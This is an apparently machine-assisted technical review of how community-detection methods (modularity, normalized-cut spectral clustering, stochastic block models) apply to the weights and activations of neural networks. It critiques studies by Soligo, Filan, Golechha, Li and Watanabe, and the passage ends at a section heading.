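Network scientists have modified *Q* for graphs in which some edges are impossible. *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks* (Barber, 2007) covers graphs with two kinds of nodes and edges only between different kinds, such as people and the events they attend. The standard formula gives each pair of people a positive chance weight, so it penalizes communities for containing pairs that can never have an edge. Barber sets the chance weight to zero for two nodes of the same kind, and to *k*ᵢ*d*ⱼ/*m*, twice the standard value, for nodes of different kinds with degrees *k*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ.

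This is the right correction for a single weight matrix, where the two kinds are the sending and receiving neurons. It also works for a network with one hidden layer, because every hidden neuron can have an edge to every input and output. A deeper layered network is still bipartite, with odd layers on one side and even layers on the other. But the formula includes edges that cannot exist, such as those from layer 1 to layer 4.

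*Community structure in directed networks* (Leicht and Newman, 2007) adapts *Q* to directed edges. The weight expected by chance for an edge from *j* to *i* is the outgoing degree of *j* times the incoming degree of *i*, divided by *m*. An edge from a node with low outgoing degree to a node with low incoming degree is more surprising than an edge in the opposite direction, so it adds more to the score. Leicht and Newman tested this on a random graph of 32 nodes in two groups, where only the direction of the edges between the groups was unusual. The undirected method could not find the groups, while the directed method misplaced only one node.

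Their formula handles nodes with unequal incoming and outgoing weight, such as the inputs and outputs of a neural network. It still allows for edges that run backwards, stay within a layer or skip layers. In fact, the directed score differs from the undirected one only if some communities have different shares of the incoming and outgoing weight, and then it is always higher. The depth cut of the eight-layer network therefore does slightly better than before:

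| Version of *Q* | Chance weight on forbidden edges | Score of the cut 1–3, 4–5, 6–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76% | 0.38 |
| Bipartite (odd and even layers) | 51% | 0.39 |
| Directed | 86% | 0.39 |

Removing the error requires a random graph that keeps the order of the layers. *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs* (Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda, 2015) proposes one, and with it every partition of the eight-layer network scores 0.

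Vasiliauskaite and Evans (2019), in *Making Communities Show Respect for Order*, question whether communities should be defined by dense connections. In a food web, sharks and groupers are similar because they eat the same prey, even if neither eats the other. Vasiliauskaite and Evans therefore group only nodes that have no path between them, and replace the edge weight in *Q* with the number of neighbours that two nodes share. In a neural network, their method could group neurons in the same layer that share inputs, but not neurons along a pathway through several layers. In the eight-layer network, it would return the eight layers.

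### Modules in small reinforcement-learning policies

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, encountered these problems in trained networks and tried a practical fix. They trained their networks, called policies, by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which action to take. The policies had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and moved an agent around a small grid. In one task the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. In another it had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles, and a third task was a three-dimensional version of this. The inputs were mostly objects' positions relative to the agent, and the outputs were moves such as left or up.

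Soligo and colleagues did not expect ordinary training to produce clear modules, so they changed the training to encourage them. They gave each neuron a position in a plane, with the layers one unit apart, and added a penalty of log((*d* − 0.95)|*w*| + 1) for each weight *w* between neurons at distance *d*. A small weight between neurons directly opposite each other adds about a ninth as much to the penalty as an equal weight that crosses the full width of the network. During training, the algorithm also swapped neurons within a layer whenever that lowered the penalty. They then removed the smallest weights and trained the networks further without the penalty.

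As the penalty increased, the networks separated into visible strands, one for each direction of movement. For example, the horizontal coordinates of objects fed into the left and right moves. When strands first appeared, the networks had about 90% fewer weights than those trained without the penalty. The agents' success fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks but only 0.8% in the key task.

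Plain Louvain did not recover these strands. It split them by depth, as in the two-lane example, and few of its communities reached from the inputs to the outputs. It also grouped inputs from different strands together if they had many strong edges to the first hidden layer. Soligo and colleagues attribute this to the standard formula, which assumes that any two nodes can have an edge.

That explanation is probably incomplete, because these networks have only four layers of nodes. With equal weights, two separate four-layer lanes have a modularity of 0.5 when kept whole and 0.42 when each is cut in half, so Louvain should have kept them whole. Cutting gives higher modularity once the total weight between the hidden layers is less than two thirds of the total on either side. In a ReLU network, rescaling neurons can change that ratio without changing what the network computes, so whether Louvain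 finds whole lanes may partly depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

The repair starts from Louvain's communities and merges them according to two scores, isolation and correlation alignment. A community's isolation is the weight inside it divided by the weight of all edges that touch it, and a partition's isolation is the average over its communities. To measure correlation alignment, Soligo and colleagues calculated the correlation between the activations of every two neurons, ran Louvain on the resulting activation graph, and compared its partition with the one from the weights. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for partitions that agree no more than expected by chance.

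Their algorithm tries merging each pair of adjacent communities, makes the merger that most increases the sum of the two scores, and repeats until no merger increases it. For the rest of their experiments, they used a further variant that runs Louvain on the network without its inputs, then assigns each input to the community it is most strongly connected to.

Averaged over tasks and penalty strengths, merging raised isolation by 16.8 percentage points (from 0.72 to 0.89) and alignment by 33.7 (from 0.31 to 0.65). The variant raised isolation by another 2.4 points and lowered alignment by 1.6. The pictures of the networks show more complete strands after merging, but the scores are weak evidence that the modules are real, because the algorithm chose its mergers to increase those scores. Isolation rises easily, since merging two communities turns the edges between them into internal edges.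 In the eight-layer network with no modules to find, merging the first two of the three blocks raises isolation from 0.56 to 0.73. Alignment would have been useful evidence if the algorithm had used only the weights, but it also used the activations to choose the communities, so their agreement with the activations can't confirm the choice.

The better evidence comes from interventions on the weights. Soligo and colleagues either set all of a module's weights to −50, which they intended as a way to disable it, or reversed their signs, and then ran 10,000 episodes. In one three-dimensional network, each of the three modules turned out to control one axis. The table shows what share of all moves were along a module's axis:

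| Axis of the module | Unchanged network | Weights set to −50 | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward | 36% | 6% | 84% |
| Left and right | 43% | 6% | 97% |
| Up and down | 21% | 6% | 90% |

Disabling a module nearly stopped movement along its axis and cut the agent's success rate from 77% of episodes to between 40% and 53%. The share of its moves that hit obstacles did not rise, so the other modules seem to have kept working. Reversing the signs made the agent move almost only along the affected axis, usually without reaching the goal, and its success rate fell to between 9% and 39%.

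These results support the claim that the groups control separate directions, but the test is less demanding than it looks because each module includes the output neurons for its own axis. Changing the weights into those neurons would probably change how often the agent moves along that axis, even if the module's hidden neurons had no special role. A stricter test would be to change only the hidden neurons and compare the effect with that of changing random groups of the same size.

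Much of the modules' clarity may also come from the penalty. In a key-task network trained with a weaker penalty, half of all moves were to the left or right. Disabling the module for that axis reduced this share only to 28%. Reversing the module's signs reduced it to 18%, whereas in the three-dimensional network reversal had made such moves more frequent.

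## Spectral clustering and the normalized cut

The Berkeley team that popularized graph clustering of neural networks used spectral clustering instead of modularity and scored the results with the normalized cut, or n-cut. This score does not compare the graph with a random one, so it avoids modularity's false assumption that any two neurons can have an edge between them. But a low n-cut can result from the network's layers, and rescaling a single neuron can change the score.

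### The normalized cut

The cut of a partition is the total weight of the edges between its groups. The partition with the smallest cut is usually useless, because it tends to separate one weakly connected node from everything else. Shi and Malik (2000), in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, wanted to divide pictures into objects and met this problem. Their solution was to divide the weight leaving each group by the group's total degree. For groups *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ,

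n-cut = Σᵢ *W*(*X*ᵢ) / vol(*X*ᵢ)

where *W*(*X*ᵢ) is the weight of the edges that leave group *i* and vol(*X*ᵢ) is the sum of its nodes' degrees. A group with only one node sends all its weight outside, so it adds 1 to the score, the most that any group can add.

The n-cut divided by *k* is the average share of a group's edge weight that leads out of the group. The earlier network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and both weight matrices are [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]]. It has two parallel paths, each with one neuron per layer and a total degree of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Four edges of weight 0.1 connect the paths, so the n-cut is 0.4/4 + 0.4/4 = 0.20. Dividing by *k* = 2 gives 0.10, the share of each path's edge weight that leads to the other path.

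If edges were placed without regard to the groups, the share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group would equal the rest of the graph's share of the total degree. Over all *k* groups, these shares sum to *k* − 1. A score of about 1 for two groups, or about 11 for twelve, therefore means that the groups have no more internal weight than expected by chance in a graph where any two nodes can have an edge.

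Layered networks can score much lower than this without having any communities. In the eight-layer network of the previous section, where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer with equal weight, cutting between layers 4 and 5 gives an n-cut of 2/7, or about 0.29. Dividing every layer into a left and a right half gives 1. If the network did have two parallel lanes, separating them would give a lower n-cut than cutting between layers 4 and 5 only if less than a seventh of each lane's weight led to the other lane.

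### From eigenvectors to groups

Shi and Malik's paper includes a proof that finding the lowest n-cut is NP-complete, even for graphs on a grid. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead. To divide a graph into two groups, give each node *i* a number *f*ᵢ and calculate

*R* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ(*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ)² / Σ *d*ᵢ*f*ᵢ²

where the upper sum runs over all edges and *d*ᵢ is the degree of node *i*. Suppose that all nodes in one group share one value and all nodes in the other group share another, chosen so that Σ *d*ᵢ*f*ᵢ = 0. Then *R* is exactly the n-cut. Searching through all such two-valued lists is the hard problem. If each node may have any value, the best list is an eigenvector of a matrix, which standard software can find quickly.

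That matrix is the normalized Laplacian, *L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*A*, where *A* is the adjacency matrix, *D* has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix only rescales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue of *L* is always 0, and its eigenvector can give every node the same number, which doesn't help to divide the graph. The eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue minimizes *R*, and the minimum is that eigenvalue, so no division into two groups can have an n-cut below it.

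Filan and colleagues used the version for *k* groups, which von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, sets out in these steps:

1. Calculate the normalized Laplacian.
2. Find the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Turn each node into a point with *k* coordinates, which are its entries in the *k* eigenvectors.
4. Group the points with *k*-means. This algorithm places *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

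In the two-path example, the two smallest eigenvalues are 0 and 0.2. The second eigenvector is 1 for every neuron in the first path and −1 for every neuron in the second. The six neurons therefore fall on two points, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and *k*-means separates the paths. Because the second eigenvalue equals the paths' n-cut of 0.20, no split into two groups has a lower n-cut.

According to *Certifying Global Optimality of Graph Cuts via Semidefinite Relaxation* (2018), the eigenvectors do not usually give exact group memberships unless the graph consists of *k* disconnected pieces, which real graphs rarely do. Von Luxburg warns that the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best partition. Her example is a graph shaped like a ladder with half its rungs missing. With 400 nodes, the best way to halve it cuts two edges, but spectral clustering splits it lengthwise and cuts 100. Her proof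 concerns a variant that measures a group's size by its number of nodes, but she gives no better guarantee for n-cut. In her view, the method is popular mainly because the linear algebra is easy.

### Assumptions about groups and edges

The researcher has to choose *k*, and the algorithm returns *k* groups whether or not the graph has distinct groups. Like most clustering methods, it also doesn't let groups overlap, which makes it a poor fit for polysemantic neurons.

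N-cut favours groups of similar total degree. If a group has a total degree of 1,000 and the edges leaving it have a total weight of 2, it adds 0.002 to the score. A group with a total degree of 10 and the same outgoing weight adds 0.2. A small module must therefore have much less outgoing weight than a large one to add the same amount to the score. This preference is reasonable for dividing a picture into objects, but nobody has shown that the modules of a neural network are of similar size.

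Edge weights must also be nonnegative. If a neuron had one edge of +1 and one of −1, its degree would be 0, and the algorithm would have to divide by zero. Filan and colleagues therefore take absolute values, which causes the loss of information described earlier.

### Rescaling one neuron

Rescaling a single neuron changes the n-cut, even though multiplying all the weights in a network by the same number does not. After the earlier tenfold rescaling of the first hidden neuron in the two-path example, the first path has a total degree of 19.39, the second has 4.81, and the weight between them is 1.21. This raises the n-cut from 0.20 to 1.21/19.39 + 1.21/4.81, or about 0.31.

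The best partition changes too. The first output's stronger edge now leads to the other hidden neuron, so moving this output to the second path lowers the n-cut to 0.30, and spectral clustering makes this move. With a factor of 1,000 instead of 10, the original two paths have an n-cut of 1.02, about the value expected by chance. Scaling every hidden neuron's incoming weights to the same norm, as Filan and colleagues did in some of their experiments, restores the n-cut to 0.20 in each case.

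### Clusterability of image classifiers

Filan and colleagues used n-cut to test whether ordinary training makes networks more modular. They set *k* to 12 and compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. A shuffle keeps the sizes of a layer's weights but changes which neurons they connect. If the trained network had a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, its groups were probably not just a product of those sizes.

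The smallest networks were MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The team also trained small convolutional networks (CNNs) on the same images and VGG, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They trained some networks with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, or with a penalty on the absolute size (L1) or squared size (L2) of the weights. They measured n-cut before and after pruning 90% of the weights. The table gives averages over five pruned networks of each kind.

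| Pruned networks | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, digits | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, digits, dropout | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

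All 20 MLPs trained without a weight penalty had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffled copies, both before and after pruning. The differences were small. In the first row, on average 74.0% of a group's edge weight leads out of the group, compared with 76.5% in the shuffled copies. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, calls such networks "still rather monolithic" in absolute terms. Dropout increased the difference. This surprised the team, because dropout should encourage neurons to spread their weights over many earlier neurons.

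Of the 40 small CNNs, 13 beat all of their shuffles before pruning: all ten trained with an L2 penalty and three of the other 30. None did after pruning. Of the 25 VGGs, only one beat all of its shuffles before pruning. Nine did after pruning, all of them among the ten trained with dropout.

The team also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet: VGG-16, VGG-19, three ResNets and Inception-V3. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. This is strong evidence that the weights are not arranged at random, but the effect can be tiny. ResNet-34 had an n-cut of 6.318 and its copies averaged 6.375, a difference of half a percentage point in the share of weight that leaves a group. This difference stands out statistically only because the copies' n-cuts had a standard deviation of about 0.001.

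### Tasks with separate parts

If networks become clusterable because different parts compute different things, training them on a task with two independent parts should make them more clusterable. To test this, Filan and colleagues built "halves" datasets, in which each picture contains two narrowed images side by side. In one version, both images belong to the same class, and the network has to name it. In the other, the classes are random and the answer is the last digit of their sum, so the network would benefit from processing each half separately before combining the results.

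For pruned MLPs trained on digits, the gap between the network's n-cut and the average n-cut of its shuffles grew from 0.11 in the same-class version to 0.72 in the sum version. For clothing, the gap grew only from 0.35 to 0.41, and the network's n-cut was slightly higher in the sum version. The "stack" datasets adapt the comparison to CNNs by putting the two images in separate input channels. Before pruning, four of the ten CNNs trained on sums had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles, compared with none of the ten trained on matching classes. After pruning, none did in either version.

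Another prediction failed when the team mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. They expected a lower n-cut than for either task alone, but pruned networks without dropout had an n-cut of 7.96 or 8.26 on the two kinds of mixture, between the 7.36 for lines and the 8.88 for digits. This result gives little support to the hypothesis that networks develop separate regions for different types of picture, though the lines were a very artificial task.

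Clusterability seems to come from learning something. MLPs trained on 60,000 random images with random labels learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With only 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorized the dataset and were more clusterable than every shuffle. The labels were the only thing to learn, so a network can have a low n-cut without having found meaningful parts in its task.

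With *k* = 4, 7 or 10 groups, most pruned MLPs still had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles (now 320 of them). With *k* = 2, none of the 40 did, and both the trained networks and their shuffles had n-cuts of about 0.3. This is probably because the two groups separated early layers from late ones. Such a partition would be expected to have an n-cut far below 1, and shuffling the weights within each layer doesn't change its n-cut.

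### Tiny clusters

Some MLPs trained with an L2 penalty had an n-cut close to zero. Filan and colleagues found that small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, and the algorithm had returned those groups. They retrained the networks until the n-cut was well above zero, reasoning that the low scores did not describe most of the network. That is probably true, but the retraining means that the published L2 averages leave out some of the networks that training produced.

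*Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance* (Zhang and Rohe, 2018) explains why this happens in sparse graphs generally. A chain of four nodes, joined to the rest of the graph by a single edge, has a total degree of 7, so cutting it off adds 1/7, or about 0.14, to the n-cut. If the rest of the graph has two large groups, each sending out a tenth of its weight, splitting the graph between them gives an n-cut of 0.20, so cutting off the chain scores better. Zhang and Rohe proved that many sparse random graphs contain such fragments in numbers proportional to the size of the graph. The fragments also produce so many small eigenvalues that they can hide the eigenvectors for the large groups.

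Adding a weak edge between every pair of nodes before clustering penalizes cuts that separate small groups. Other researchers had already proposed this remedy, and Zhang and Rohe tested it on 37 real networks by hiding half of the edges, clustering with the rest, and scoring the groups on the hidden edges. Plain spectral clustering tended to find groups of a few hundred nodes or fewer, and some of these groups contained none of the hidden edges. With the weak edges added, the groups were larger and scored better. Filan and colleagues could have tried this instead of retraining, although the added edges would also link neurons that cannot be connected in the neural network.

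Fragments may also explain why, in the table above, shuffled copies of the MLPs with an L1 penalty had an average n-cut of 2.72, far below the trained networks' 10.06. An L1 penalty leaves a few large weights among many near zero, and shuffling them can easily create small, barely attached groups. If fragments are the cause, failing the shuffle test does not show that those networks lack larger communities.

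### Training for a low n-cut

Filan and colleagues also tried to make networks more clusterable by adding eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian to the training loss. The Cheeger inequalities justify this by guaranteeing that a graph whose second eigenvalue is small can be divided cleanly in two, and later work extended the result to more groups. Eigenvalues also have simple derivatives, so training can adjust each weight to lower them. In the symmetric form of the Laplacian, which has the same eigenvalues, the derivative of an eigenvalue with respect to entry (*i*, *j*) is the product of its eigenvector's entries for nodes *i* and *j*.

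The test used small MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and images of digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. The team trained ten networks with a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues, and ten without it. After pruning, the average n-cut was 5.51 with the penalty and 7.11 without it. Seven of the penalized networks had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffled versions, compared with four of the others. Accuracy on new images was 89.6% with the penalty and 93.4% without it.

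Without pruning, the n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93, but the n-cut of the shuffled copies fell further, from 10.04 to 8.14. Only one of the ten penalized networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. Filan and colleagues describe the penalized networks as more clusterable both in absolute terms and relative to their shuffles, but the second claim holds only after pruning. In the unpruned networks, the penalty seems to have lowered the n-cut largely by changing the sizes of the weights.

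A simpler method had a larger effect. Before training, the researchers randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten labels, then multiplied the weights between neurons with the same label by 4.6 and the other weights by 0.6. Pruned MLPs trained on digits from this starting point had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their shuffles, with no loss of accuracy. Much of this initial structure evidently survives training. The method had little effect on CNNs and VGGs.

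### One weight matrix at a time

*Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) clusters a single weight matrix instead of the whole network. The matrix's input and output neurons form a bipartite graph, so the paper uses a method that computer scientists developed in 2001 for another bipartite graph, that of words and documents. The method divides each weight by the square root of the product of its row's sum and its column's sum, then applies singular value decomposition (SVD), which yields pairs of vectors. One vector in each pair gives coordinates to the input neurons and the other to the output neurons.

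This is the same calculation as before in a more compact form. *Randomized SVD Approximations for Spectral Co-Clustering of Word-Document Matrices* (2026) states that each singular value equals 1 minus an eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian. In the two-path example, the first weight matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.8, corresponding to eigenvalues of 0 and 0.2. Working with one matrix at a time also prevents misleading depth cuts, since separating the inputs from the outputs would cut every edge. However, the researcher gets separate groups for each matrix and has to work out how they continue through the network.

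The original method for documents, as *TextLuas* (2015) describes it, runs *k*-means once on the words and documents together, so each cluster can contain both. Golechha and colleagues run it separately on the inputs and the outputs, and each run numbers its clusters arbitrarily. Their score is the share of weight that connects input and output clusters with the same number, but the published algorithm has no step to match the clusters across runs. In the two-path example, the score would be 0.9 with the right matching and 0.1 with the wrong one.

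With two clusters, an ordinarily trained network scored 0.6, where chance would give 0.5 for clusters of equal size. Golechha and colleagues concluded that such networks are too entangled to study one cluster at a time. If the clusters were correctly matched, this agrees with the small differences that Filan and colleagues found. The score fell as the number of clusters, *k*, rose, but the score expected by chance, 1/*k*, also falls. Golechha and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on weight between clusters, which raised the score to 0.99.

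### Lobes of features

Spectral clustering can also group features by how often they are active together. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) did this for about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and counted how often each pair of features was active in the same block. They turned these counts into edge weights in five ways, including Jaccard similarity and the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

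With *k* set to 2, one group of features was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With *k* set to 3, the English group split into one part for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers. Li and colleagues call these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain. All five edge-weight formulas produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

They then tested whether features in the same lobe also have similar directions in activation space. They clustered the features again, this time by direction, and measured how well the two partitions agreed. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above its level when they shuffled the labels of the direction clusters, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its level for random directions.

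These figures show that direction and co-activation are related. But they do not show how cleanly the lobes separate, because with 16,000 features even a modest relationship would be many standard deviations from chance. The lobes are also "functional" only in the sense of functional connectivity, so they may mainly reflect the types of document in the dataset.

Spectral clustering requires non-negative edge weights, but the phi coefficient, which matched the directions best, is negative for features that occur together less often than chance predicts. Li and colleagues clustered the directions using cosine similarities, which can also be negative, and they describe applying the algorithm directly to these values. For two features that are each active in 1% of blocks, phi cannot fall below about −0.01, but thousands of small negative values can noticeably lower a feature's degree. The analysis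 is worth repeating with the negative values set to zero.

Language models have more structure than two or three lobes can capture. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used conductance, a relative of n-cut that scores one group at a time, to cluster data on how small Pythia language models respond to changes in their training data. It found 510 clusters, half of which matched a sparse autoencoder feature. Li and colleagues leave open whether single features, small groups or whole lobes are the best units for studying a model.

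## Stochastic block models

Modularity maximization and spectral clustering look for groups with many edges inside them. A stochastic block model (SBM) instead groups nodes that have similar connections to the rest of the graph, whether or not they have edges to each other. This suits a layered neural network, where units in the same layer have no edges between them. Fitting an SBM can also determine the number of groups, which may be one.

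### The model and its likelihood

An SBM generates random graphs. Each node belongs to one of *B* groups, and a table gives the probability of an edge between any two groups, or within one. Every pair of nodes then gets an edge or not, independently of all other pairs. For an unweighted graph with adjacency matrix *A*, the formula in Peixoto (2017), in *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling*, is equivalent to

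log *P*(*A*) = Σ [*A*ᵢⱼ log *p*ᵢⱼ + (1 − *A*ᵢⱼ) log(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)]

where the sum runs over all pairs of nodes and *p*ᵢⱼ is the table's entry for the groups of nodes *i* and *j*. *P*(*A*) is the likelihood of the groups and the table, given the observed graph. Fitting the model means looking for groups that make it high.

The formula doesn't favour edges inside groups, so an SBM can group the sharks and groupers from the earlier food web. *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks* (Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of English text, where nouns often follow adjectives but seldom other nouns.

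In the eight-layer network with equal weights, where meaningless cuts by depth raised modularity, an SBM can treat each layer as a group and set the edge probability to 1 between adjacent layers and 0 otherwise. The likelihood is then 1, the highest possible value. If the network consists of two separate lanes, an SBM with 16 groups, one for each lane's part of each layer, also has a likelihood of 1.

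The groups in these examples lie within layers, so a lane appears as a chain of eight groups that the researcher has to trace through the table. The layers are usually the strongest pattern in such a graph, but the researcher already knows them, so only the divisions within a layer are informative.

### Degrees and weights

Under the basic SBM, all nodes in a group have about the same degree. Peixoto shows that, with two groups, this model divides a network of political blogs from the 2004 American presidential campaign by number of links rather than by politics. The degree-corrected SBM gives each node its own parameter θ and sets the expected number of edges between nodes *i* and *j* to θᵢθⱼλ, where λ depends only on their groups. This version separates the two political camps.

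Degree correction could also help with the rescaling of neurons. A single θ per neuron cannot account for opposite changes to its incoming and outgoing weights, but a directed model with a separate parameter for each direction can, at least in the expected weights. Even this model cannot restore edges that a cutoff has already removed.

In a weighted SBM, the table contains a probability distribution of edge weights for each pair of groups. *The Colombian legislative process, 2014-2025* (2025) uses one to find topics in legislative texts. The nodes are words, the edge weights are counts of how often two words occur together, and the groups are the topics. Counts of how often two features are active together have the same form. For trained weights, a researcher could choose a normal distribution, which allows negative values, and so keep the signs that most other clustering methods require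 them to discard.

### How many groups?

A model with more groups can always fit a graph at least as well as one with fewer, so the likelihood alone cannot determine the number of groups. Peixoto chooses the number that minimizes the description length, which is the number of bits needed to record the model plus the number needed to record the graph once the model is known. Extra groups increase the first term and reduce the second.

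Suppose the two-lane network has 100 units in each layer. Each unit has edges to half of the next layer, and a model with one group per layer does not specify which half, so recording the edges takes about one bit for each of the 70,000 pairs of units in adjacent layers. Splitting every layer by lane makes the edges completely predictable. In a simple code, the split adds one bit for each of the 800 units and about 1,050 bits for the extra table entries, so it saves about 68,000 bits overall.

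Peixoto tested the method on a network of American college football teams, with an edge between two teams that played each other. The shortest description had ten groups, which closely matched the teams' conferences. After he placed the edges at random, the shortest description had one group.

The method can also find too few groups. In a graph of 64 separate cliques (sets of nodes with all possible edges between them), each with ten nodes, it merged the cliques in pairs. This happened because the method penalizes the size of a table that grows with the square of the number of groups. A nested SBM, which describes the table with another SBM, found all 64.

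Description length can also help choose between versions of the model. For the political blogs, the version without degree correction needed 89,938 bits, while the best version with it needed 84,890. Another version lets a node belong to several groups, which seems ideal for polysemantic neurons. However, Peixoto reports that in most real networks, overlapping groups do not give the shortest description. A model without overlaps can always represent them by adding a separate group for each mixture. It is not yet known whether neural networks are an exception, but comparing description lengths could answer this.

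### Describing a graph or explaining it

A random graph can appear to have clear groups if one searches hard enough. Peixoto generated a graph of 5,000 nodes in which every edge was equally likely, then reordered the nodes in two ways. Each ordering showed a different, striking block pattern. Both patterns describe the edges accurately, but neither is evidence of how the graph was generated.

Peixoto (2021) distinguishes descriptive from inferential methods. Descriptive methods, such as modularity maximization, search for a partition with some desired property. Inferential methods, such as fitting an SBM, infer which process could have produced the graph and how much of the pattern is due to chance. Peixoto suggests choosing between them by asking whether the conclusions would change if the graph turned out to be completely random. If they would, he argues, a descriptive method is unsuitable.

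A researcher who only wants to divide a large network into manageable pieces can use a descriptive method. The claim that training produced modules requires inference, because that claim would be false if the groups were due to chance.

An SBM is still a poor account of how training works, because it assumes that once the groups are known, the remaining details of the graph are random. In a trained network, those details are part of the computation, since two neurons in the same group may take input from different members of the previous group. The edges in an activation graph are also not independent. If neuron A is strongly correlated with B, and B with C, then A and C are usually correlated too. A good fit shows that the groups compress the graph, but they may have no distinct function.

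Several partitions may also be about equally plausible. In a well-known friendship network from a karate club that later split in two, the partition with the shortest description put everyone in a single group. But partitions with more than one group had about half of the total probability, and they included both the actual split and a division into leaders and followers. Reporting only the best partition would hide these alternatives.

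### A model of one layer at a time

The closest thing to an SBM in interpretability research is the method in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018). Like the team's earlier method, it analyzes the network layer by layer.

The method first uses a threshold ξ to turn the weights into four tables of zeros and ones. One table marks the weights from the previous layer that are at least ξ, and another marks those that are at most −ξ. The other two do the same for the weights to the next layer. For each community, the model has a probability π that a unit belongs to it. For each community, each unit in a neighbouring layer, and each sign, it also has a probability τ that a member of the community has a strong connection of that sign to that unit.

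An expectation–maximization algorithm fits the model by repeating two steps:

1. For each unit, calculate the probability that it belongs to each community. This is proportional to π times the probability of the unit's observed connections under that community's values of τ.
2. Recalculate π as the average membership in each community, and each τ as the share of the community's members with that connection, counting uncertain members in proportion to their probability.

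Watanabe and colleagues ran 200 rounds from each of 300 starting points and kept the result with the highest expected log-likelihood. They then assigned each unit to its most probable community.

Keeping the signs lets the method separate the "top" and "bottom" neurons of the four-pixel network, which have opposite patterns in the two incoming tables. But Watanabe and colleagues used sigmoid neurons, whose output is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) for a total input of *x*. Reversing the signs of such a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's function if the next layer's biases are adjusted to compensate. Two neurons that do the same job can therefore have opposite signs and end up in different communities, a problem that ReLU neurons don't have.

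Members of a community have the same connection probabilities, as in an SBM, and need not be connected to each other. However, these probabilities depend on the individual unit at the other end of the edge, rather than on that unit's group as in an SBM. If each neighbouring layer has 45 units, three communities require 540 values of τ, while an SBM with three groups in every layer would need 36 probabilities for the same four tables. The layer-by-layer model is more flexible but can more easily fit noise.

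The separate fits also do not show which community in one layer continues a given community from the layer before. The researchers set the number of communities by hand, although an SBM could have chosen it by minimizing description length.

### Three hidden subnetworks

To test the method, Watanabe and colleagues generated data from three independent random networks, each with 15 units per layer and two hidden layers. They merged the three networks' inputs and outputs and trained one network on the combined data, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The method divided each layer into three communities that matched the three original networks.

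This was an easy test, because the networks were independent and the researchers told the algorithm to find three communities per layer. Watanabe and colleagues had tried a harder version with their earlier model, which ignored signs. They added up to ten bundles of connections between parts of the three networks before generating the data. The method recovered the three parts almost correctly with up to seven bundles, but not with eight or more.

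The 2018 paper adds two scores for what a community does. The input score measures how much the activations in the community change when one input is replaced with its average over the training data. The output score measures how much each output changes when the activations of the community's units are replaced with their averages. Both scores are the square root of a mean squared change. The input score adds up the squared changes of all units in the community, so large communities tend to score higher.

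In the three-network test, each community mainly responded to the inputs of one original network and mainly affected that network's outputs. The output score is a form of ablation, so the result is evidence about function as well as wiring.

The results were less clear in a network that classified drawings of ten shapes, such as hearts and arrows. One community of central pixels contributed to several classes, especially "cross", "ribbon" and "face". But with ten communities per layer, several had similar roles, and Watanabe and colleagues suggest that fewer communities might have been better.

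Finding the communities requires a threshold, ξ, although calculating the scores does not. The threshold was 0.3 in the synthetic test and 0.005 or less in the other two experiments. This choice can greatly affect the results. The earlier paper trained 300 networks on data from three independent sources and measured the correlation between their error on new data and the modularity of their communities, using a graph whose edges counted shared neighbours. At one strength of the weight penalty, the correlation was −0.43 with a threshold of 0.3, meaning that networks with clearer communities tended to make smaller errors, but 0.04 with a threshold of 0.6.

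### The detectability limit

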